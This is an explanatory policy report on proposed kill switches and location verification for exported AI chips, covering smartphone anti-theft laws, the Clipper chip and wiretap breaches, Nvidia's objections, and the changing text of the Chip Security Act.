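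Smartphones are a fairer test than any single incident because two American states required anti-theft functions across a whole product, and both supporters and critics followed the results. Minnesota passed its law in May 2014. It requires new phones to come with "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, at no cost to the buyer (State of Minnesota, *Minnesota Statutes 2025*, 2025). The law does not say what the function must do. MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported The Verge's criticism that the law did not require a kill switch.

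Under the version of California's law in State of California's *2017 California Code* (2017), any smartphone made from July 2015 and sold in the state must have a function that can make it useless to a thief, even after a factory reset. The phone must prompt its owner to turn the function on during setup, but the owner can refuse, and can restore a phone that has been locked. Emergency calls must still work, and a government agency that uses the function to interrupt someone's service must comply with a separate law on such interruptions.

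Opponents had predicted serious abuse. The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, warned that the shutdown message could not stay secret because every phone company would have to know it. Computerworld reported CTIA's fear that hackers could run through sequences of phone numbers and permanently disable groups of phones, including those of soldiers and police officers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, agreed that phone theft was a serious problem but opposed California's bill in a letter (EFF, 2014). One of its lawyers, Hanni Fakhoury, worried that stalkers and violent partners might disable a victim's phone (Schneier on Security, *Cell Phone Kill Switches Mandatory in California*).

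Smartphone thefts fell after Apple introduced its own lock in September 2013. In the following 12 months, iPhone thefts dropped by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015). Smartphone thefts in London halved. SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* gave the same iPhone percentages for a longer period, January 2013 to December 2014, which began before the lock existed. eWeek reported a Consumer Reports estimate that thefts across the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014.

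All these declines came before either state's requirement took effect in July 2015, so the laws cannot have caused them directly, though the prospect of legislation may have encouraged manufacturers to act sooner. The evidence that the lock itself discouraged thieves is better. In the first five months of 2014, thefts of iPhones in New York fell by 17% while thefts of Samsung phones, which did not yet have a comparable lock, rose by 51%, according to The Register's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. Thieves seem to have switched to phones they could still sell.

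Apple's lock did not reduce iPhone thefts everywhere. In *Does the kill switch work?*, DeGrasse described a Wall Street Journal analysis of four cities. Almost two years after Apple introduced the lock, thefts were well down in San Francisco and Oakland but roughly unchanged in Austin and Seattle. DeGrasse suggested that thieves could still sell a locked phone for parts, and that many owners had never turned the lock on.

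California's requirement may have helped with that second problem. Robberies involving smartphones in San Francisco fell by 22% between 2015 and 2016, and the district attorney credited the law. But property crime in the city also fell by 9%. If phone robberies would have fallen by 9% without the law, the remaining decline was about 14%, and some of that would have been due to locks that manufacturers had already adopted voluntarily.

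It is harder to tell how much abuse followed. Police record stolen phones, but there seems to be no comparable count of maliciously locked phones, and a victim of a violent partner may never report a locked phone. The "Oleg Pliss" extortion took place a year before the two requirements came into force and exploited a feature Apple had introduced voluntarily. In the decade since, there have been no public reports of the mass shutdown that CTIA feared.

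The design of the locks probably helped. Each phone is locked through its owner's account, so a thief with one password can lock only one person's devices. Locking a million phones that way would require stealing a great many passwords or breaking into Apple itself. The phone's owner also wants the switch to work and can turn it off if it causes trouble. A chip-level switch meant to stop smuggling would have neither protection. One signing key might control a whole product line, and the law would have to prevent the owner from turning the switch off, because the owner might be the smuggler.

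### Keys and wiretaps built for the state

Mandatory shutdown has fewer precedents than mandatory eavesdropping, and critics of chip controls often draw on the history of eavesdropping. Their favourite example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 for voluntary use. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt phone calls strongly enough to keep out criminals and foreign spies, while still letting American investigators with legal authority listen.

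Under this method, called key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a key in case someone with legal authority needs it. Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, so neither could use it alone. At the start of each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. The chip then sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, the temporary key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a checksum, which is calculated from the other data and lets the receiver detect errors or changes.

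To listen to a call, investigators would record it along with the access field, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their halves of that chip's key. They would then combine the halves to recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation. A user might try to avoid this by omitting the access field or replacing it with nonsense, so the receiving chip verified the checksum and would not decrypt anything if it was wrong.

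In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check was too weak. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random block of data had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could test random blocks on his own chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype card Blaze tested. That was too slow for starting a phone call but fast enough for sending a file. The receiving chip would accept the false block and decrypt the message normally, but investigators who tried to use the block would recover only nonsense. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the average search time, so a 32-bit checksum would have raised it to more than five years.

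Blaze's technique let users evade government surveillance, but it did not help outsiders read anyone's messages, because the conversation was still encrypted with a key that outsiders did not have. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, wrongly says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Opponents of Clipper also feared that someone might steal the escrowed keys. That danger was real, but the chip failed commercially before anyone had much reason to try. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever used it.

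An attack in Greece provides stronger evidence that outsiders can take over access designed for the state. For several months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's Ericsson-made telephone exchanges contained software for legally authorised wiretaps, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system for managing and logging them. The intruders installed hidden software in the exchanges that activated the tapping function and sent copies of calls to phones they controlled.

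The operation was discovered only because a fault in the intruders' software stopped some text messages from arriving, which led Ericsson to investigate. No court has established who was responsible. The company that owned the exchanges was not using their wiretap function, but the intruders could, and the system that might have recorded its use was missing. An AI chip maker could create a similar weakness if, for convenience, it put the same shutdown circuit in every chip when only one country's law required it. Operators in other countries might have no reason to monitor a function they never used.

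The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into several of these companies. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Such information could show Chinese intelligence which of its agents the US was watching.

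The joint statement on Salt Typhoon confirmed that a hostile state had obtained sensitive information that existed because of surveillance orders. It did not say that the hackers had entered the companies through the mandatory wiretap systems or used those systems to eavesdrop, although the case is often cited as proof that the systems let China listen to Americans' calls.

### How much of Clipper carries over to a kill switch

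Opponents of chip controls commonly invoke Clipper, as NVIDIA does in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Clipper threatened the secrecy of people's conversations, while a kill switch threatens the availability of their machines. An operator can often restart a machine after a shutdown, but nobody can make an exposed secret private again. Victims also notice a shutdown immediately, whereas the people whose phones were tapped in Athens suspected nothing for months.

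In other respects, availability is harder to protect than confidentiality. An eavesdropper must keep using stolen access to benefit from it, and each use risks discovery, whereas a saboteur can wait for years and strike once. A wiretap also rarely causes immediate physical harm, but a sudden shutdown can if a hospital or transport system depends on the machines.

Clipper and an emergency stop command also differ in how often the authorities need the key. Police carry out wiretaps routinely, so many people would have had to handle requests for Clipper's escrowed keys. But the key for an emergency stop command could stay locked away nearly all the time. A licence-based switch would lack this advantage, because the issuer has to sign new licences continually.

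Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison with Clipper for another reason. The bill would require companies to verify that exported AI chips remain in authorised places. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, argues that checking locations in software has little in common with Clipper. The software would need no new hardware and could not read a chip's data, observe its computations, slow it down or switch it off. The process would also be open and run by the companies, while Clipper was a classified government programme with a secret algorithm. The bill also says that it may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch.

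This is a good answer to opponents who equate a location check with an escrowed key, but it is not a defense of a mandatory kill switch, and the group does not offer it as one. A kill switch, like a location check, would not read anyone's data. But a switch that could withstand a determined smuggler would probably need special hardware, as Clipper did, and might well be under a government's control.

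Several lessons from the wiretap cases apply to a kill switch, even though misuse of a wiretap threatens secrecy and misuse of a kill switch threatens availability. A central store of keys would be a target for spies. A dormant function needs monitoring as much as an active one. Clipper also supports the case for public review, because Blaze, who worked outside the agency that designed the chip, found a weakness that its designers had either missed or accepted.

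Blaze's finding is also relevant to licences for AI chips. Clipper was designed to enforce a rule against the device's owner, who could keep guessing until the device accepted a guess. AI chip licences would also have to be enforced against the chips' owners, with more money at stake. If smugglers found a comparable flaw, they could keep using their chips indefinitely, while operators who obeyed the rules would still be exposed to a false shutdown.

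## What did Nvidia reject in 2025, and what became of the proposals?

In August 2025 Nvidia rejected hardware that would let somebody else disable its chips without the user's knowledge and consent. As of early December 2026, no American law had required such hardware, but one congressman had planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting, and a Senate bill would have required the Commerce Department to study ways of altering smuggled ones. Neither idea appears in the version of the bill that a House sponsor put forward in June 2026. It would require checks on whether exported chips had been smuggled, and its only mention of kill switches is a provision that nothing in the bill requires one. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act.

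### A lock on unlicensed chips

In early May 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips before he entered Congress, told Reuters that he was preparing a bill against chip smuggling. The bill would make exported AI chips report their location and prevent them from starting up without a valid licence under the export rules. The startup lock would be harder to build than the location reporting, but Foster thought it was time for detailed talks with the chip makers.

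A boot lock is a licence-based switch that acts only when a chip starts. A smuggled chip that was already running would keep running until a fault, power cut or software update forced a restart. Honest owners would also be most exposed at a restart. If a storm cut the power to a data centre with 20,000 chips, and each chip needed permission from a licensing server to restart, an attacker who had disabled that server could keep all 20,000 off, even though he could not have stopped them while they were running. Storing a long-lasting licence on each chip would remove this danger, but a smuggler could then keep restarting the chip until the licence expired.

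Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 8. The bill would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before anyone exported them or moved them within or between foreign countries. Licensed exporters would have had to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. In return, the bill offered the possibility of looser export controls, with "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries.

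The bill's second stage could have led to a kill switch, though the bill did not mention one. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have had to study what other mechanisms chips should carry, including ways to prevent tampering, to check what work a chip was doing, and to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally. That last phrase could cover slowing a chip down, locking it at start-up as Foster wanted, or stopping it. If the Secretary judged any of these methods appropriate, the bill obliged the Secretary to require it within two years of finishing the study. A kill switch could therefore have become compulsory about three years after the bill became law, without another vote in Congress.

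Although the phrase covers only illegally acquired chips, a designer would have to put the function in every chip for export, because nobody at the factory can know which ones will be smuggled. Honest buyers would then also risk having their chips shut down by mistake.

Cotton's bill anticipated part of the security objection. The study had to consider whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities, how easily someone could tamper with it, and what it would cost to defeat it on a large scale. But the bill's only instruction to the Secretary about safety when imposing the new mechanisms was to "prioritize confidentiality". This would protect the secrets on a chip, but a kill switch mainly threatens the chip's availability.

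Foster became a co-sponsor of the House version of the Chip Security Act. The location part of his plan was now the bill's central requirement, but the boot lock remained only as a possible result of a study.

In July, *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's list of AI policies, recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. It did not recommend a way to switch the chips off.

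### The Chinese regulator's summons

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to sell in China within the limits of American export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 by requiring a licence for each sale, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant the licences. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called backdoor security risks in the H20.

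The regulator gave two reasons for its suspicion. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence from any chip.

Neither reason shows that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia had been selling the chip for more than a year before Cotton introduced his bill, and the bill would not have needed to require a feature that exported chips already had. A technology can also be mature without a manufacturer having installed it. Still, the accusation was hard to disprove, because a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and a buyer cannot check them all for hidden circuits. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them.

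Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise doubts about the H20. It wanted Chinese companies to buy more chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, and the doubts would encourage that even if they were unfounded.

### Reber's case against a hardware switch

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded on August 5 in a blog post that the company's GPUs, the processors on which most AI systems run, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese. Reber was trying to persuade both Chinese customers, who feared that the chips already contained a kill switch, and American politicians, who were considering requiring one.

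His main technical argument is that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. Good security, he writes, relies on "defense in depth", several layers of safeguards that prevent any one weakness from shutting down a system. A switch controlled by one signing key across a whole product line would break this rule. But Nvidia's recent GPUs already depend on a few keys to some extent, because they accept only firmware signed by the company. A mandatory switch would make this weakness worse.

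Reber also calls kill switches and backdoors "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and says Nvidia's GPUs are in CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars, city traffic controls, casino machines and game consoles. These uses are a good reason not to put a switch in every GPU, but they are less relevant to the bills in Congress, which cover a much narrower group of chips. Cotton's bill applied to products in certain categories of the export-control list, and the 2026 House version excludes chips that are not meant for data centres. A false shutdown of data-centre chips could still harm a hospital that relies on an AI service, but its scanners would probably keep working.

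Reber also argues that the law should make companies fix vulnerabilities, not create them. He cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let one program read another's data. After researchers disclosed them in 2018, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger. The example supports fixing weaknesses quickly, but those flaws were accidental and nobody expected any benefit from them. A kill switch is supposed to have a benefit, which legislators would have to weigh against the risk. Reber rejects any such weighing when he writes that single-point controls are "always a bad idea".

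Reber's argument about trust had the most immediate evidence behind it. He warns that built-in switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and the Chinese regulator had already used lawmakers' proposals against an American product in its summons five days earlier, although Congress had not passed anything. Other governments might reasonably have the same suspicions if a law did pass. The argument is difficult for Nvidia because it also counts against openly discussing a kill switch, and against location tracking, which the Chinese regulator had cited too.

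Reber describes the proposals he opposes as controls that could disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent", and he later rejects any "good" secret backdoor. The reference to consent limits the post's scope the most. Buyers would know about a switch required by a published law, but it is harder to say whether they would consent to it. A company might agree to the switch when it bought the chip, but it would not agree to each shutdown, and a smuggler would never agree to the switch at all. Reber's objection does not cover a switch that a data centre's operator installs and controls.

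Supporters of chip controls sometimes compare them with the features that find or erase a lost phone. Reber replies that those features are optional software that the user controls, whereas a hardware switch would be permanent and outside the user's control. He is right that control is the most important difference. Even California's mandatory phone lock lets the owner opt out, which a law against chip smuggling could not allow. Whether the switch is in hardware or software matters less, because a firmware switch that the owner could not remove would raise the same problem.

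Reber compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer should not be driving. Texas Auto Center, the dealership whose former employee allegedly disabled customers' cars, had a very similar control. The case supports Reber's fear of misuse, but it also shows that sellers and lenders sometimes accept the risk so they can enforce payment.

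The post accepts some remote monitoring of chips. Reber writes that Nvidia has always supported "open, transparent software" for tasks such as diagnostics and performance monitoring, as long as the user knows about it and consents. This position left Nvidia free to offer tracking software, which it did within four months.

### China turns away from the H20

Suspicion of the H20 continued in China after the post. On August 10 an online account linked to CCTV, the state broadcaster, alleged that a hardware backdoor could give the chip a remote shutdown function. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. Nvidia then asked some suppliers to suspend work on the H20.

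By September the campaign had extended beyond the H20. That month the Financial Times reported that China's cyberspace regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

It is unclear how much the proposals in Washington contributed. Beijing had wanted to reduce its dependence on American chips for years, and the Financial Times also reported that Chinese officials had taken offence at remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about selling China inferior products. The talk of tracking and shutdown seems to have given the regulator a respectable public argument for a policy it may have favoured anyway. A country without its own chip industry would have had less reason to make the accusation and, if it believed the accusation, fewer alternatives to American chips.

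Nvidia did not recover its position in China. By December 2026, it had stopped selling even the H200 there, a more powerful chip that the US government was still willing to license case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

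### How the bill changed

The Chip Security Act moved slowly at first. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0. In June its House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differs from Cotton's bill on almost every point that matters for a kill switch.

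| | U.S. Senate bill, May 2025 | U.S. House of Representatives amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a mechanism must do | Verify a chip's location | Show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year |
| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Yes | No |
| If the Secretary finds further mechanisms appropriate | "Shall" require them | "May" require them |
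| Priority when designing those mechanisms | Confidentiality | Reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks |
| Kill switches | No mention | Nothing directs the Secretary to require one |
| Right to waive the rules | None | Yes, on certain grounds of competitiveness and national security |

The amendment's new description of the mechanism's purpose gives companies much more choice. A "chip security mechanism" does not have to be part of the chip. It could be a regular inspection in which someone counts the chips in a data centre, a statement by a reliable company that none are missing, or a check that times a chip's replies to a trusted server. An inspection adds nothing to a chip's attack surface, so a Secretary worried about sabotage could comply with the law without changing the product. The amendment also says that it does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware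 for location checks.

Some people thought Congress had made the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that the committee's version called for "periodic" inspections without making them random, which would give a dishonest company time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also thought the deadlines were far too long and suspected that industry pressure had extended them. The June amendment relaxed the central duty further. The committee had required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment requires it only as far as the Secretary's recommendations support it, and those recommendations must be cost-effective and preserve America's technological lead.

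### Does the clause forbid a kill switch?

Supporters of the bill point to its kill-switch clause to reassure people who share Reber's concerns. The clause begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" and lists six items. The first is to require any mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Geofencing would make a chip stop or lose functions outside an approved area, so it amounts to a kill switch triggered by location.

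To "direct" officials to do something is to order them to do it. Read literally, the clause means that Congress has not ordered a kill switch, but it does not bar the Secretary from choosing one. Congress could have written that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch, or that nothing in the section "authorizes" one.

This would matter if a future Secretary wanted a switch. The Secretary would have to assess possible enhancements to the original mechanisms two years after the amendment became law, and then once a year for three more years. The list of methods to study no longer includes Cotton's reference to modifying smuggled chips, but it still includes any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The Secretary "may" then require the enhancements. To justify a kill switch, the Secretary could argue that it prevents unauthorised use and that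 the clause limits only what Congress orders, not what the department decides.

There are good replies to this argument. The enhancements are supposed to improve mechanisms for detecting whether a chip has been diverted, and turning a chip off does not help locate it. The Secretary must also give priority to reducing cybersecurity risk. Finally, the clause treats a kill switch in the same way as a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. If it let the Secretary require a kill switch, it would also let the Secretary require a serious security hole, and Congress is unlikely to have meant that.

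The rest of the list suggests that the drafters did not choose the word "direct" very carefully. Under one item, nothing directs the Secretary to limit the department's other enforcement powers. Lawyers would normally write that the law itself does not limit those powers. Huizenga's drafters seem to have put several different kinds of safeguard under one opening phrase that does not quite suit them all.

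The clause does not order a kill switch, and the surrounding text makes it difficult, but not clearly illegal, for the Secretary to require one. A company might have trouble getting a court to hear a challenge to such a requirement, because the amendment adopts a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts the department's export decisions from the usual court review of federal regulations.

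Even an outright ban in this section might not prevent every kill switch. The Commerce Department can already attach conditions to export licences, and the amendment preserves its other powers, so an administration might try to make a kill switch a condition of selling to a particular country. The clause also wouldn't stop a chip maker from building one voluntarily, perhaps to win permission for sales that the department would otherwise refuse.

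A foreign buyer, in India or Brazil for example, would probably see the clause as a useful sign that Congress does not currently want a kill switch, but not as a guarantee that a later Secretary will not want one. The amendment exempts chips in the United States, so American customers would not face the same uncertainty about their own machines. That difference might make foreign governments more suspicious.

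### Industry's objections and the sponsors' answers

The bill's opponents have made two main objections, one about security and the other about feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes the first, comparing the bill's mechanisms with the Clipper chip and arguing that access built for the authorities can also let in attackers.

The comparison fits Cotton's original bill better than Huizenga's amendment. The original bill could have led the department to require hardware that altered a chip's operation against its owner's wishes. The amendment allows methods that give nobody access to the chip, and requires the Secretary to consider new vulnerabilities before asking for anything further. A badly written location program could still provide a way in, as could any other software in a data centre.

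The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had argued since introducing the bill in May 2025 that the technology already existed, but Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this.

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had taken a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he recalled that Nvidia's representatives responded to the proposed safeguards in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

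Foster sponsors the bill, so he has a reason to remember the conversation favourably, but Nvidia's later conduct makes his account easy to believe. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed the location feature to Reuters but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

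The trade group and Foster may also have been talking about different things. An engineer can be confident of writing software that reports a chip's rough location and still doubt that it would defeat a well-funded smuggler who physically possesses the chip. "Untested" is a fair description of how well the software would resist such a smuggler. Neither side's statement supports a kill switch, however. Foster was describing the anti-smuggling checks in the current bill, and nothing in the reported conversation suggests that Nvidia had agreed to the boot lock in his original plan or thought it would be safe.

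### The hearing and the defence act

Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so attaching a disputed measure to it is often the best way to get that measure into law. Lawmakers can still drop the measure at the last moment, as they did in 2025 with a different bill to restrict chip exports, the GAIN AI Act. It would have made chip makers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described its omission from that year's defence bill as a massive win for Nvidia.

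The next attempt had more support. In July 2026, senators moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other export measures in the defence bill. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

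A scandal then added to the pressure on Nvidia. Reporters and members of Congress were asking whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, had diverted some to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. By November 10, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, had predicted that the allegations would help the chip measures through Congress.

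Nvidia tried to show that it could police its own sales. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported that, days before Huang was due to testify, the company announced tighter restrictions on sales to foreign countries. Foreign companies that rent out AI computing power would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which Faisal says can track processors for American government audits.

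This was a change from Reber's 2025 post, which had contrasted dangerous hardware controls with optional software. Sixteen months later, Nvidia was making tracking software a condition for an important group of customers. The policy arguably met Reber's standard of knowledge and consent, since these customers would know about the software and have to agree to it, but the software was no longer optional. It was still a tool for monitoring chips, and the announcement did not change Nvidia's opposition to kill switches.

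Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Its chair, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, asked whether Americans could trust companies with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted, but he told Scott he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

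In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given its former executive confidential information. He also announced that Nvidia's chief security officer, the post Reber held when writing in 2025, would now report directly to him. He did not mention kill switches or take a position on the Chip Security Act.

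Huang's admission strengthens the case for checking where chips go, because it leaves no serious dispute that smuggling happens. It offers less support for a kill switch, because Congress cannot infer from it how many smuggled chips a remote shutdown would stop or how many honest owners it would put at risk.

Before the hearing began that day, Scott had signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, backed all three. She wanted every chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which describes a location check, not a means of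 shutdown.

The leaders had not released the final text by December 4, and both chambers still had to vote on it. If the defence act keeps the verb "direct" from the June wording, a future Secretary could still claim the power to require a kill switch. If the negotiators replaced it with "authorize", the act would give the Secretary no such power, though the department might still try to use its older licensing powers.

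## Does checking a chip's location require the power to turn it off?

A chip's location can be checked without the power to turn it off. The check takes a signed reply from the chip and a measurement of how long the reply took. Neither changes what the chip can do, so the checks that Congress was preparing to require in December 2026 would not in themselves create a kill switch. But they would put in place several things a kill switch needs, including a way to identify each chip remotely and a network of servers the authorities trust. Some advocates of location checks have also suggested that a chip should slow down or stop if it fails one.

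### Timing a chip's reply

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A simple version has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that a device with this chip's key replied and that the reply is new.
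4. The landmark measures the time from challenge to reply and works out how far away the chip could be.

The greatest possible distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 1 millisecond came from at most 100 kilometres away, and one that takes 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,000 kilometres away.

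Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to southern Malaysia, and the chip responds to a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. It must be within 400 kilometres of Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there, but the response time doesn't show which building it is in. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, likewise said that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

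A smuggler cannot pass this test by slowing the reply. If the chip is really in Shanghai, its answer already takes too long, and any added delay increases the calculated distance. Routing the traffic through another country has the same effect. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that a suspiciously large range of possible locations would itself justify alerting the authorities.

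This check depends on the chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who copied the key could load it onto an ordinary computer near the landmark, which would answer almost at once while the chip worked in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it would have to do nearly as well among hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model before a regulator could rely on it.

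### How accurate the checks are

Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables rarely run straight and internet traffic often takes detours. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai. A signal from Seoul to Bratislava and back takes slightly less time, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond reply could have come from up to 35,600 kilometres away, farther than any two places on Earth are from each other. Landmarks are therefore useful only if they are fairly close to the chips and well connected to them.

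An unsigned technical memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how to get better estimates. The landmarks first time signals among themselves to learn how long messages normally take in their region. Several of them then send the chip about 20 pings each, keep the fastest reply and combine their results. According to the memo, one research team was accurate to within 100 kilometres in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another did about as well in the United States using 450.

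CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy of location checks at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site. For 20-mile accuracy, a system has to predict the signal's round-trip time to within about a third of a millisecond.

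Any of these figures would be good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but nearby places on opposite sides of a border are harder to tell apart. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and IAPS estimates that a smuggler could lease a private fibre line between them for $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Messages on such a line avoid the usual detours, so a chip in Kaliningrad might reply quickly enough to seem to be in Gdansk.

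A private fibre line can distort an estimate based on normal internet delays, but it cannot beat the limit set by the speed of light in fibre. A radio link could, because radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 kilometres per second, faster than light does in fibre. If the formula used that higher speed, nobody could beat the limit, and a 1-millisecond reply would mean a distance of at most 150 kilometres. But many honest chips would then reply too slowly to prove they were nearby. IAPS's experiments suggested this might happen more than half the time. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reported frequent false positives.

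The method has already worked on a real AI chip, Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports a successful demonstration, and CAIS Action Fund cites working prototypes. IAPS thought that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But a demonstration by people who want the check to succeed is a much easier test than an attack by a smuggler who has the chip in his own building and months to work on it.

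### Reporting a location and acting on it

Software that checks a chip's location needs permission to read the chip's identity and ask it for a signature. A kill switch also needs permission to control the chip, for example to change its speed or prevent it from starting. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* makes the same distinction by listing ping-based checks separately from geofencing, which limits what a chip does.

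The difference between reporting a chip's location and shutting the chip down matters most when a check is wrong. Suppose landmarks check 100,000 chips a day, all of them where their owners say they are, and 0.1% of the checks fail. If the system only reports locations, investigators get 100 false alarms a day and can rerun those checks. The unsigned memo recommends comparing readings over hours or days before flagging a chip. If chips stop working whenever they fail a check, 100 legitimate chips stop each day.

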